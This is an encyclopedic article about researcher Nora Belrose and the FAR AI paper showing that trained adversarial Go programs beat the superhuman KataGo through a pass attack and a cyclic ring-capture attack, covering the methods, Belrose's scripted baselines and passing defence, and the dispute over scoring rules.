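# Nora Belrose and the paper "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs"

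## Belrose at FAR AI and how the Go paper was published

Nora Belrose is an AI researcher who heads the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a group devoted to open AI research. The team studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. In 2022 Belrose was on a team at FAR AI, a non-profit for AI safety research, that looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, even when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. These programs otherwise play Go badly and lose to human amateurs.

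The result surprised people because it upsets the usual ranking of players. KataGo is stronger than the best professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had also played against KataGo and used it to analyse their games since 2019, and as far as the team knew, nobody had noticed the weakness. One would also expect a program that learns by playing itself tens of millions of times to have encountered every simple trick.

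### Belrose's other work and the move to EleutherAI

FAR AI's author page, *Nora Belrose*, lists the Go paper and two others from this period that have little to do with Go. The earlier of these two, from September 2022, describes "imitation", a software library with code for seven algorithms that learn from human behaviour or judgement. Three copy a demonstrator, three are designed to infer the demonstrator's goal from behaviour, and the seventh learns from comparisons between pairs of behaviours.

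The later paper, from March 2023, introduces the tuned lens, a method for reading the intermediate steps of a language model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers before it predicts the next word. For each layer, the tuned lens learns an affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that turns the layer's internal state into a prediction of the next word, so researchers can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer. Belrose and the co-authors tested it on models of up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and less biased than an earlier method, the logit lens.

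Belrose probably moved to EleutherAI around the time of that third paper, but the date is uncertain. FAR AI includes the tuned lens paper among its publications but lists Belrose's affiliation as EleutherAI, which suggests an overlap in early 2023, though the label may have been written later than the paper. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists Belrose as Head of Interpretability, without a starting date. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $2,642,273 for EleutherAI over four years so that Belrose could do interpretability research and hire others to help, but its notice is also undated.

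### Go, and how KataGo plays it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and then removes the whole group from the board. Much of the skill is in judging, long before any capture, whether a group is alive (the opponent cannot capture it) or dead (its owner cannot save it).

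A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring the team used, each side counts its own stones plus the empty points it alone surrounds. White, who moves second, receives a fixed bonus called komi, here 6.5 points; the half point prevents a draw.

People and programs finish a game differently, and this later caused a good deal of argument. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The team's games followed Tromp–Taylor rules, which suit computers because they count the board as it stands. The team modified these rules to first remove enemy stones that lie inside groups provably safe from capture. To get the points for any other dead stone, a player has to capture it before the game ends.

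David Wu created KataGo and described it in 2019. It has a policy network, which gives each possible move a probability of being the right one, and a value network, which estimates who will win. (Strictly, these are two outputs of one network with a shared trunk.) KataGo can play straight from the policy, with no search. Normally it looks ahead first by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. From a position x where KataGo is to move, the search steps to the follow-up position c with the highest value of

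V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate over all positions examined from c onwards, P(c) is the policy's probability for the move that leads to c, S counts the positions examined from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with good value estimates so far. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability but have been explored little. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and picks the move with the lowest result. It uses the same network for both players, so it predicts the opponent's moves from KataGo's own evaluations. When the search reaches a position outside the existing tree, the network evaluates that position, the search adds it to the tree, and the next walk starts from the top. The number of visits is the number of positions examined before each move. At the end, KataGo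 is most likely to play the moves that the search explored most.

KataGo learned by self-play, training its network on the results of games it played against itself. Its strongest well-rated network at the time of the main experiments, which the team called Latest, was trained on roughly 57 million such games, many of them from a crowdsourced run on volunteers' computers. Self-play gives the network plenty of practice in positions that KataGo tends to play into, but very little in positions it would never reach against itself.

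### How strong the victim was

Whether Latest counts as "superhuman" depends on how many visits it uses per move. The team estimated its strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. They started from another program, ELF OpenGo, which had used 80,000 visits per move to win all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They assumed that this put ELF OpenGo at least 400 points above the best human, who was then rated 3,845, and worked down from there using matches between programs. In one match, Latest without search won only 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network with 1,600 visits.

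| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No search | about 2,738 | weak professional |
| 8 | about 3,063 | top 500 in the world |
| 512 | about 4,500 | over 600 points above the top player |

By this estimate, Latest becomes superhuman at roughly 128 visits. A slightly older KataGo network with no search ranked about level with a top-100 European player on KGS, an online Go server, which supports the bottom of the scale.

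The threshold of 128 visits is approximate. Twenty straight wins support a true win rate of at least 83 per cent, which is less than the 90 per cent the team assumed. The calculation also assumes that Elo differences add up from one pairing to the next, which is clearly not true of the adversaries (programs trained only to beat one fixed opponent, the victim). At 512 visits, though, the margin over the best human is wide enough to allow for a fair amount of error.

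### From preprint to conference paper

The team released the paper's first version in November 2022 under a more modest title and presented it at two workshops of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. This version contained only the pass attack, which wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, ending the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, presented at the Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported a win rate above 99 per cent against KataGo with no search and above 80 per cent against KataGo with near-superhuman search. In the abstract for the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, Wang and colleagues gave the second figure as "above 50 per cent".

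The title first included "Superhuman" in the paper's second version, in January 2023. FAR AI's page for the paper by Wang and colleagues, dated 8 January, lists a win rate above 77 per cent against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. The change came from a second attack, the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring-shaped group that KataGo wrongly rates as safe. The team also re-ran the pass attack with settings closer to those of real matches. It was much weaker and could no longer exploit Latest at 32 visits or more, so the claim about superhuman play depends on the cyclic attack.

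In February 2023 a third version added a stronger cyclic adversary and reported that Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, had learned the cyclic attack and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help. The last major revision accompanied the paper's acceptance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Hawaii from 23 to 29 July 2023. It described the KataGo project's attempt to fix the weakness by training on examples of the cyclic attack, and reported that the team had overcome this defence.

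ICML's page lists the paper by Wang and colleagues as an oral, meaning a talk in the main programme. ICML 2023 had 155 orals among 1,828 accepted papers and 6,538 submissions, or about one oral for every 42 submissions, according to a third-party count in Paper Copilot's *ICML 2023 Venue Overview*.

The ICML version has no public review record, so readers cannot tell which objections the team had to answer. ICML assigned at least three reviewers to each paper that year and released their reviews to the authors, but it did not announce the publication of accepted papers' reviews until 2025. FAR AI's page cites an entry on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, but under the "Professional-Level" title and without Pelrine among the authors, which suggests that the entry is for the earlier version. The first round of reviews also could not have covered everything in the final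 text. Submissions were due on 26 January and ICML sent out reviews on 13 March, but the final text includes tests on a KataGo network released on 17 May.

### Press coverage and the quarrel over the rules

The public argument about the paper began with its first version. In November 2022, *Befuddling AI Go Systems*, a report in the AI trade publication Synced, explained the pass attack and noted that both Go players and machine-learning researchers had questioned it. Ars Technica also covered the work. On 18 December 2022, a member of the Go forum Life in 19x19 started a thread titled *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, which linked to the Ars Technica report and the preprint, and asked whether the finding might help improve KataGo.

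The objection was about scoring. In a typical win by the pass attack, the adversary has a few stones scattered through an area that KataGo dominates. Any human opponent would call those stones dead and remove them, and KataGo would win by a wide margin. Tromp–Taylor scoring leaves them on the board, where they keep the area from counting as KataGo's territory. According to Synced, critics on Reddit argued that the same tactic would lose badly under more common rules. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs* similarly argued that the attack abused technicalities of computer Go that KataGo was never designed to take into account, but then added a note that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

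The team replied in the paper's second version. KataGo has optional features that make it pass in a more human way, and the team had switched them off. KataGo had also trained under many variants of the rules. The modified Tromp–Taylor set was the most common, and Wu estimated that it made up between a few per cent and 20 per cent of the training data. The rules were therefore not foreign to KataGo, which had trained on them and was set to use them when it lost. This does little to answer Go players who find the wins meaningless. The cyclic attack answers them better because it captures a large group, which counts under any rules.

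By February 2023 the dispute had shifted to the word "superhuman". Wu joined the discussion under a forum post titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

### Who did what

Wang and Gleave contributed equally as lead authors. According to the contribution statement in the first version, Wang invented the pass attack's search method and ran and analysed most of the experiments, while Gleave managed the project and wrote most of the text. Gleave also founded FAR AI and, on a personal page for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describes the organisation as a non-profit that incubates new research agendas in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

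The idea for the project came from Michael Dennis, who had constructed a board position that KataGo handled badly. The paper shows one such position, in which Black can always win by following one simple rule, but KataGo, playing both sides, loses as Black 40 per cent of the time. Tom Tseng tested whether attacks on one KataGo network also worked on another, and Viktor Pogrebniak built the software that trained the adversary against increasingly strong victims. Yawen Duan ran some of the earliest experiments, Joseph Miller made the website with the example games, and Sergey Levine and Stuart Russell gave general guidance.

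According to the contribution statement, Belrose "implemented and ran the experiments for baseline adversarial policies" and did the same for the passing defence. The baselines are simple hand-written attacks that the team compared with its trained adversaries. The passing defence is a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result can still change. Belrose was third of ten authors in the first version and fifth of eleven in the ICML version, with the same stated contribution in both.

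The statement does not credit Belrose with either of the trained attacks, but the second depended on Belrose's work. After the passing defence blocked the pass attack, the team trained a new adversary against KataGo with the defence turned on, which produced the cyclic attack.

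## Adversaries trained to beat KataGo

The team wanted to know whether an opponent could beat KataGo without being better at Go. They had to limit what the opponent could do, because one that could tamper with KataGo would win easily, and a stronger program would win without revealing any particular flaw.

### What the adversary may do

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the adversary plays as an ordinary opponent and can only place a stone or pass on its turn. It also has "grey-box" access to KataGo, meaning it can run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but cannot read the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this rules out attacks that use the weights to calculate which inputs would cause the worst errors.

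KataGo stays fixed throughout, so it does not learn from its defeats, whereas a person who lost ten games in the same way would probably try something else. This setup is realistic for software that people can download or buy, because an attacker can practise against a private copy for as long as they like.

The team measured the computing power the adversary used as well as its win rate. Otherwise, training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply would have counted as an attack. They also wanted the adversary to lose to players KataGo beats, because this would suggest it was exploiting a specific weakness.

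### How the adversary learns

The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, a procedure the team called victim-play. It trained only on positions where it was its turn to move, because training on KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in Latest. Starting at random encouraged it to explore unusual strategies, but also made it lose almost every game at first. It could still learn from these losses because the team reused KataGo's training method, which also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board.

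The team also had to change the tree search, because a search that uses one network for both players, as KataGo's does, would predict KataGo's replies poorly. Their main replacement was A-MCTS-S, short for adversarial Monte Carlo tree search with sampling. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in an imagined continuation, the search runs KataGo's policy network and picks a reply at random according to the network's probabilities. When it is the adversary's turn, in a position x, the search steps to the follow-up position c with the highest value of

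V′(c) + α · P(c) · √(S′(x) − 1) / (1 + S′(c))

This is KataGo's rule with a few changes. P(c), the probability of the move leading to c, now comes from the adversary's policy network. S′, the count of positions examined, excludes those where it is KataGo's turn, unless the game has ended there. V′(c), the average value estimate, covers only the positions that S′ counts and uses the actual result for finished games. The constant α works as before. After the search, the adversary picks each move with a probability proportional to S′(c)^(1/τ), so a smaller τ favors the most explored move more strongly.

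Suppose a trap works only if KataGo replies carelessly, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a 90 per cent probability. A search that assumes good replies would reject the trap. A-MCTS-S follows the careless reply about nine times in ten, so it rates the trap highly.

A-MCTS-S predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did no search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo searches more. A more accurate version, A-MCTS-R (R for recursive), runs a new KataGo search each time it is KataGo's turn in the adversary's search tree. This multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits facing KataGo with 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits per move. The team therefore trained with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R mainly to test how much a better prediction would help.

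Even a rough simulation of KataGo's search can help the adversary. The team found five games in which the cyclic adversary had reached a winning position against KataGo with a million visits, then made a losing mistake. When they replayed the decisive positions with A-MCTS-R, simulating 10 KataGo visits corrected the mistake in two positions, 100 visits corrected it in three, and 100,000 corrected it in all five.

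Finally, the team used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. The pass adversary started against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and worked up to Latest, with KataGo always playing without search. It moved on to the next opponent whenever it won more than half its games. The cyclic adversary's curriculum had 28 stages, starting with a much earlier and smaller network. After the adversary reached Latest, the team raised KataGo's visits in steps, mostly by doubling them, up to 131,072. In most of these later stages, the adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games before moving on.

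### The pass attack and its collapse

The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest when Latest played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 graphics chip. The team estimated that training Latest had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the attack used about 0.13 per cent as much computation.

In a separate sample of 250 games, Latest passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points one move before losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so these positions are not inherently too hard for a neural network. The team suspected that they were very different from the positions in KataGo's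 self-play games.

A little search stopped most of these losses. With KataGo at 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent. A-MCTS-R raised the win rate to 88 per cent, but won only 8 per cent of games when KataGo used 16 visits. Giving the adversary more visits did not help. Search probably catches the mistake easily because KataGo has to look only a move or two ahead to find the final score.

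### The cyclic attack

For a while, the next training run, against KataGo with the passing defence switched on, seemed to be failing. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave recalled that the team considered cancelling the run but let it continue because they had idle chips. A few days later the adversary's win rate rose sharply.

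At around 220 million training steps, the adversary was trapping large groups that were short of liberties, only some of which were rings. This beat Latest without search but almost never beat it at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it did not start to beat KataGo with search enabled consistently until near 500 million. By then it was setting traps that closed several moves before the capture, which made them harder for a search to detect.

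The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in these matches:

| KataGo's settings | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest, no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Latest, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Latest with passing defence, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Latest, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Latest, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The results at 4,096 visits are the most reliable, since they come from large samples at a setting well above human strength. The test at ten million visits had only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little under 60 per cent to a little over 80. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel in that test, which makes it somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread. Still, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and the adversary probably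 won most of its games even at that setting.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14 per cent of the estimate for Latest but would still be expensive for a hobbyist. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of that estimate, won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with the passing defence on. The adversary played about a million training games, under 2 per cent of KataGo's total, but many took a lot of compute because KataGo was searching deeply.

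### One game in detail

Pelrine analysed a game in which KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits and the passing defence, against a slightly earlier version of the cyclic adversary. The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent. A strong human player would also have preferred Black's position.

On move 20 the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that Go players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspected this made the later attack easier, because KataGo tends to ignore moves in areas where it is already strong.

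On move 74 the adversary began to use its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left. Over more than a hundred moves, KataGo's group there grew into a ring, cut off from the rest of its stones. KataGo could have saved the group at any time before move 189 and won easily. Pelrine thought even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after the adversary's move 189 the group could not escape. According to *Game analysis*, a page on the team's website, the game lasted 298 moves and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

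KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning sometimes falls and recovers before the program loses. In another game on the same page, the estimate was 91 per cent on move 248 and below 1 per cent on move 250. It was back above 99 per cent by move 254, then collapsed and recovered once more before the adversary captured the group on move 273.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a game it is losing to the cyclic attack. The estimate often drops only one move before the capture. This suggests that the network misjudges whether the ring is safe, rather than detecting the danger and choosing a poor defence.

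David Wu's explanation starts from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group whose branches end, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again, so that eight liberties might count as sixteen or more.

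The shortcut would rarely hurt KataGo in self-play. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method that handles them. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu also said that Go programs were already known to misjudge such groups a few years earlier; the new part was an opponent that could produce them reliably.

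The best evidence for Wu's account comes from editing positions. When Wu broke the ring but kept the other important features, including the surrounded group inside it, KataGo usually stopped misjudging the position. So the ring itself matters, but this does not prove that the network is counting the same liberties twice. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation but had not directly confirmed the mechanism.

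The error may also involve eyes, the enclosed empty spaces that protect a group from capture. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. If KataGo counts the same eye twice as it goes around a ring of stones, it will rate a vulnerable group as permanently alive. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the program Leela Zero, Wu recommended investigating eyes first. Two eyes make a group safe almost regardless of what surrounds it, whereas the value of extra liberties depends on the surrounding fight, so a miscount of liberties is harder to detect.

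The team also compared the network's internal activity on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. At layer 26, two or three of the network's 256 channels (separate maps of the board that the layer computes) differed across the whole board. The same channels differed when the team compared Latest with a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. As a check, the team moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed no unusual change.

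These channels are clearly connected with rings, but the error may start elsewhere. The later network began to differ strongly from Latest at around layer 21, so layer 26 may only pass on an earlier mistake. The team examined just a few positions and did not report changing the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. The measurements also do not show what the channels compute, so the error could be a repeated count of liberties, a repeated count of eyes, or something else.

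Later work weakened the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can combine information from distant points directly. Even with 65,536 visits, the program lost 78 per cent of its games to an adapted cyclic adversary. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, though it could still contribute in KataGo. Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a more likely cause, which fits Wu's point about scarce examples. However, they reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out convolution and did not test a strong program trained without self-play.

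### How far search helps

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary's falling win rates do not prove that KataGo judges rings better. When KataGo searches more, the adversary predicts its moves less accurately, and fewer rings might happen to form.

To separate these effects, Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each at KataGo's last chance to win. When the team gave KataGo 5,000 visits in these positions, it preferred a winning move in two of them. With 50,000 visits it did so in five, and with 500,000 in eight. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it suggests that search improves KataGo's judgement.

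The adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. The team compared 25 wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against KataGo at ten million visits. The average distance between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the earliest possible capture was 6.4 moves in the first set and 8.4 in the second.

Five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits were harder still. The team gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in each, around a hundred times more than is usual in matches between computers, and it chose a losing move in all five. This is probably partly because the search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. If the network rates every continuation as a win, little directs the search toward the one that saves the group. Unlimited search would eventually find the right move.

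### Beating KataGo without playing well

A team member who was a novice at Go beat both adversaries. The team also ran the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so strength at Go is not a single scale. The adversary wins against KataGo because it has learned the mistakes this particular opponent makes. Knowing those mistakes is of little use against an amateur who sees that a group is in danger and defends it.

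One weakness of the human games as evidence is that the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. The team doubted that a better model of human players would have helped much, because the adversaries also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. As the cyclic adversary improved against Latest, it got worse against a much weaker early network, which made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do. Some of those moves happened to save the network's large groups.

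An experienced Go player in the LessWrong comments noticed a similar dependence on KataGo's habits. After reaching a winning position, the adversary often made moves that should have lost the game. KataGo rarely punished these mistakes, so training did little to discourage them. Human players using the same attack usually closed off their opponent's chances once they were ahead.

The experiments cannot show how many other weaknesses KataGo has. Training rewards the adversary for winning, so once it finds a strategy that works, further training is unlikely to produce another. It found the cyclic attack only after the team had blocked the pass attack. A failed search would not have shown that KataGo was safe either, and the team nearly stopped this search too early.

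The results also cannot show how common such weaknesses are outside Go. The team acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable and proposed testing the method on strong systems in other games and settings. The attack depended on a fixed opponent, unlimited practice and a clear result at the end of each game. Where an attacker lacks these, a similar flaw could exist but be much harder to find.

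## Belrose's hand-written attacks and passing defence

The pass adversary's games look like nonsense. It fences off a corner, scatters stones over the rest of the board and wins when KataGo passes. Belrose wrote simple scripted attacks to test whether an untrained program could do just as well by scattering stones, and a rule against early passing to test whether the pass caused KataGo's losses.

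### Scoring with dead stones on the board

Both experiments depend on how Tromp–Taylor rules treat dead stones. In *The game of Go*, Tromp (2014) defines a player's score as the number of their stones plus the number of empty points that reach only their colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. A single enemy stone inside a large empty region can therefore stop the player who surrounds the region from scoring its empty points.

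In an invented example, Black has walled off a corner with 20 stones around 30 empty points, and White has nothing inside. Black also has 6 stray stones elsewhere. White has 45 stones, and the remaining 260 empty points lie in regions that touch both White's stones and a stray black stone. White's groups are strong but not provably safe, so the team's rule change, which removes enemy stones from provably safe areas, does not apply. Both players pass.

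| Scoring | Black | White, with komi of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tromp–Taylor, strays stay on the board | 20 + 6 + 30 = 56 | 45 + 6.5 = 51.5 |
| Human players agree to remove the strays | 20 + 30 = 50 | 311 + 6.5 = 317.5 |

Black wins by 4.5 points under Tromp–Taylor scoring. Two human players would agree that the strays were dead, and White would get the other 311 points on the board and win by 267.5. White's mistake was to pass before capturing the strays, which would have won the game easily under Tromp–Taylor rules too.

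### Four scripts against KataGo

Belrose wrote four attacks by hand, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* calls Edge, Spiral, Random and Mirror. None of them uses learning or search. Random picks any legal move with equal probability. Edge treats the board as nested square rings and plays a random legal point on the outermost ring that still has one. Spiral also works inwards from the edge, but in a fixed counterclockwise order.

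Mirror uses an old strategy called Mirror Go, copying KataGo's last move reflected across one diagonal of the board. If KataGo plays on that diagonal, Mirror reflects the move across the other one. If a stone already occupies the reflected point, Mirror plays the nearest legal point, counting steps along the grid lines. All four scripts respond to a KataGo pass by passing if that wins the game.

Edge did best, winning 45 per cent of its games as White when Latest used no search. None of the scripts worked well once Latest had at least 4 visits.

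When the scripts did win, it was usually because of komi, the 6.5 bonus points given to White, and they almost never won as Black. This is probably because the players take turns, so without captures they have about the same number of stones on the board when KataGo passes. If scattered stones have made nearly all the empty space neutral, the scores before komi are almost equal, and komi decides the game.

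The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. Its advantage over scattered stones probably comes largely from its fenced-off corner, which gives it territory of its own as well as spoiling KataGo's.

An older KataGo network, the first one the pass adversary had trained against, did much worse, losing every game to Edge and Random when it played without search. By the end of its training, the pass adversary won only about 22 per cent of games against this network. It could beat Latest almost every time, yet it did worse than random moves against a weaker opponent. The team attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the adversary had adapted to Latest's mistakes at the expense of everything else.

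The team based the scripts on what the trained adversary did, so the results do not show what someone could have written without first seeing the adversary play. None of the four scripts deliberately secures a corner before scattering stones, and a slightly longer script that did so might have come closer to the trained attack. Kellin Pelrine, who had not yet joined the team, suggested something similar in the Reddit thread that xutw21 started about the paper in November 2022, writing that a human could apparently mimic the attack with ease.

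The scripts also scored their own games, whereas KataGo scored the others. Gleave said in the thread that the team did this so it could run the same scripts against other Go programs on equal terms, and that it had checked that the two scoring methods agreed.

### A rule against early passing

In the team's sample, KataGo had passed in every game it lost to the pass adversary, but it might have gone on to lose anyway. The passing defence removes the early pass and leaves KataGo's network and search as they were. It works in four steps:

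1. KataGo searches as usual and gives each possible move, including a pass, a probability.
2. The defence sets the probability of every move inside KataGo's own pass-alive territory to zero.
3. If KataGo has any other legal move on the board, the defence sets the probability of passing to zero as well.
4. If it has none, KataGo may pass.

The KataGo project's rules page defines pass-alive territory in terms of pass-alive groups, which the opponent could not capture even by playing any number of moves in a row. Pass-alive territory for Black is a connected region without Black stones, as large as it can be. Every Black group bordering the region must be pass-alive, and at most one point in the region may lack a neighbouring stone from one of these groups.

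The limit of one point stops White from living inside the region, because White would need two separate eyes there, each including a point that touches no Black stone. KataGo finds pass-alive groups with an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976, so the defence could use a function already in KataGo's code.

Step 2 deals with a side effect of the ban. In a finished position, KataGo often strongly favours passing and has no good alternative. If the defence only banned passing, KataGo might fill in its own territory, use up its groups' liberties and eventually lose those groups.

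In the invented example, White's groups are not pass-alive, so White still has legal moves outside pass-alive territory and cannot pass. White can use these moves to capture the stray stones or make the surrounding groups provably safe. Once the only legal moves left are inside White's own pass-alive territory, White can pass without losing points, because the modified rules remove any enemy stones there before counting.

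With the defence on, the pass adversary lost all 1,600 games in one test and all 1,000 in another. The early pass therefore caused its wins, at least for this adversary, which had no chance to retrain. The adversary also loses when KataGo plays to the end for other reasons, as shown in games against KataGo with 8 visits on FAR AI's *Pass attack* page. Tony Wang, a novice, also kept playing in two games on FAR AI's *Human games* page, and beat the pass adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points.

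The team also tested whether the defence had changed KataGo's playing strength. They matched the defended version of Latest against the ordinary one for 1,000 games with no search and another 1,000 with 2,048 visits. The defended version won 456 and 461 games respectively. Both results are far enough below 500 that the defence probably weakened KataGo, but only by around 30 Elo points. By comparison, the team estimated that going from no search to 512 visits adds more than 1,700 Elo points.

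### What the defence cost

With the defence on, KataGo keeps playing even when one side has clearly won. In a test between programs this only takes computing time, but human opponents would find it frustrating.

The defence also relies on hand-coded knowledge of Go. Its central idea, a region where the opponent can never live, has no obvious counterpart in most other tasks. The defence did not change KataGo's network, which still evaluated these positions poorly. It only prevented KataGo from acting on those evaluations by passing.

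The defence also created a new weakness in positions called seki. In a seki, opposing groups share their last few liberties, and whichever player fills one first has their group captured. Both players should therefore leave these points empty and pass if they have no useful move elsewhere. But the shared points are not in either player's pass-alive territory, so the defence requires KataGo to play on them instead of passing.

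The paper shows a position with a seki in the bottom left corner, in which KataGo, playing Black, has almost won. With 128 visits, the ordinary version of Latest passes and wins by 8.5 points. The defended version has to play one of the two shared points. White then plays the other, captures Black's stones, takes the whole corner and wins by 25.5 points.

The team discovered this problem when they trained another adversary against the defended program, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random ones. The adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the defended version of Latest this way but lost to the ordinary version, so the flaw was in the defence, not in KataGo itself. The rule was correct for the attack it was written to stop but wrong in a situation its designers had not allowed for, which is a common risk with patches of this kind.

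### The argument over the rules

Many Go players thought all this was irrelevant because they did not accept that the pass adversary had won. In xutw21's thread, a commenter who gave their rank as 6 dan, a strong amateur level, called the research worthless and an insult to the Go community. Another compared it to a full research paper about a bug report. This second commenter also objected to Gleave's description of Tromp–Taylor rules as the standard for testing Go programs, saying that Chinese and Japanese rules were far more common.

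Pelrine made a more technical objection. KataGo had trained under rules that did not require it to capture enemy stones inside pass-alive territory. If the team's tests did require this, they penalized KataGo for playing as it had been trained, and the attack targeted the documentation of the rules more than the program.

Gleave replied that the team had not changed KataGo's scoring, and that the disputed territory was not pass-alive. A human would call White's area secure, but if White kept passing, Black could capture the stones around it. The exemption in KataGo's training rules did not cover these positions, so KataGo would have lost them in training too.

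Pelrine then pointed out that Black's corner was not pass-alive either, and asked why it counted. Gleave answered that it contained no White stones. A single White stone there, even a hopeless one, would have made the corner neutral, and White would have won on komi. Pelrine agreed that there was probably more to the attack than an exploit of the rules, and later joined the team.

KataGo's network also receives the rules in force as input, so it had the information it needed to play correctly. Its optional features for human-style passing could not have affected its play in most of the experiments, because the KataGo tool that ran those matches does not support them.

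A little search usually stopped KataGo from passing, which is perhaps the best evidence that it wasn't playing by human rules. If it had been, looking further ahead would only have confirmed that passing was fine. The software applied the right rules, but the network's judgement without search was wrong under them.

The critics still had reason to question how much the result mattered. *The game of Go* lets players agree on which stones to remove after two passes, and ends the game with the board as it stands only after four. Under those rules, KataGo would have had another turn to correct its mistake. A human opponent would not have accepted the adversary's wins, and no serious user would have run KataGo with so little search.

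David Wu, whose view fell between the two sides, thought the research was good overall but objected to describing KataGo with 64 visits as "near-superhuman". That estimate came from normal games, and there was no reason to expect KataGo to be as strong in positions so unlike those it had trained on. Wu added that KataGo typically uses millions of visits per move or more in competitions.

Wu also gave an example of a similar weakness unrelated to scoring. The "flying dagger" is a complicated opening pattern in which the best moves often lead to rare shapes. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other programs trained by self-play, misjudged many of its variations, and people who had studied those variations could exploit the errors. KataGo avoided the problem only because its developers had added training on variations chosen by humans.

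### From the defence to the cyclic attack

One commenter in the thread had called the fix extremely simple, suggesting that KataGo be given more search or be prevented from passing too early. The team's defence took the second approach, and it worked against the pass attack. The team then repeated the whole training procedure with the defence switched on. According to the contribution statement, Tom Tseng trained against the defended program and ran the experiments on it.

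Without the defence, new adversaries could have kept relying on the passing trick. On its *Adversarial policies in Go* page, FAR AI describes the defence as a way to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack. Belrose's rule therefore tested the pass attack and was also part of the search for its successor.

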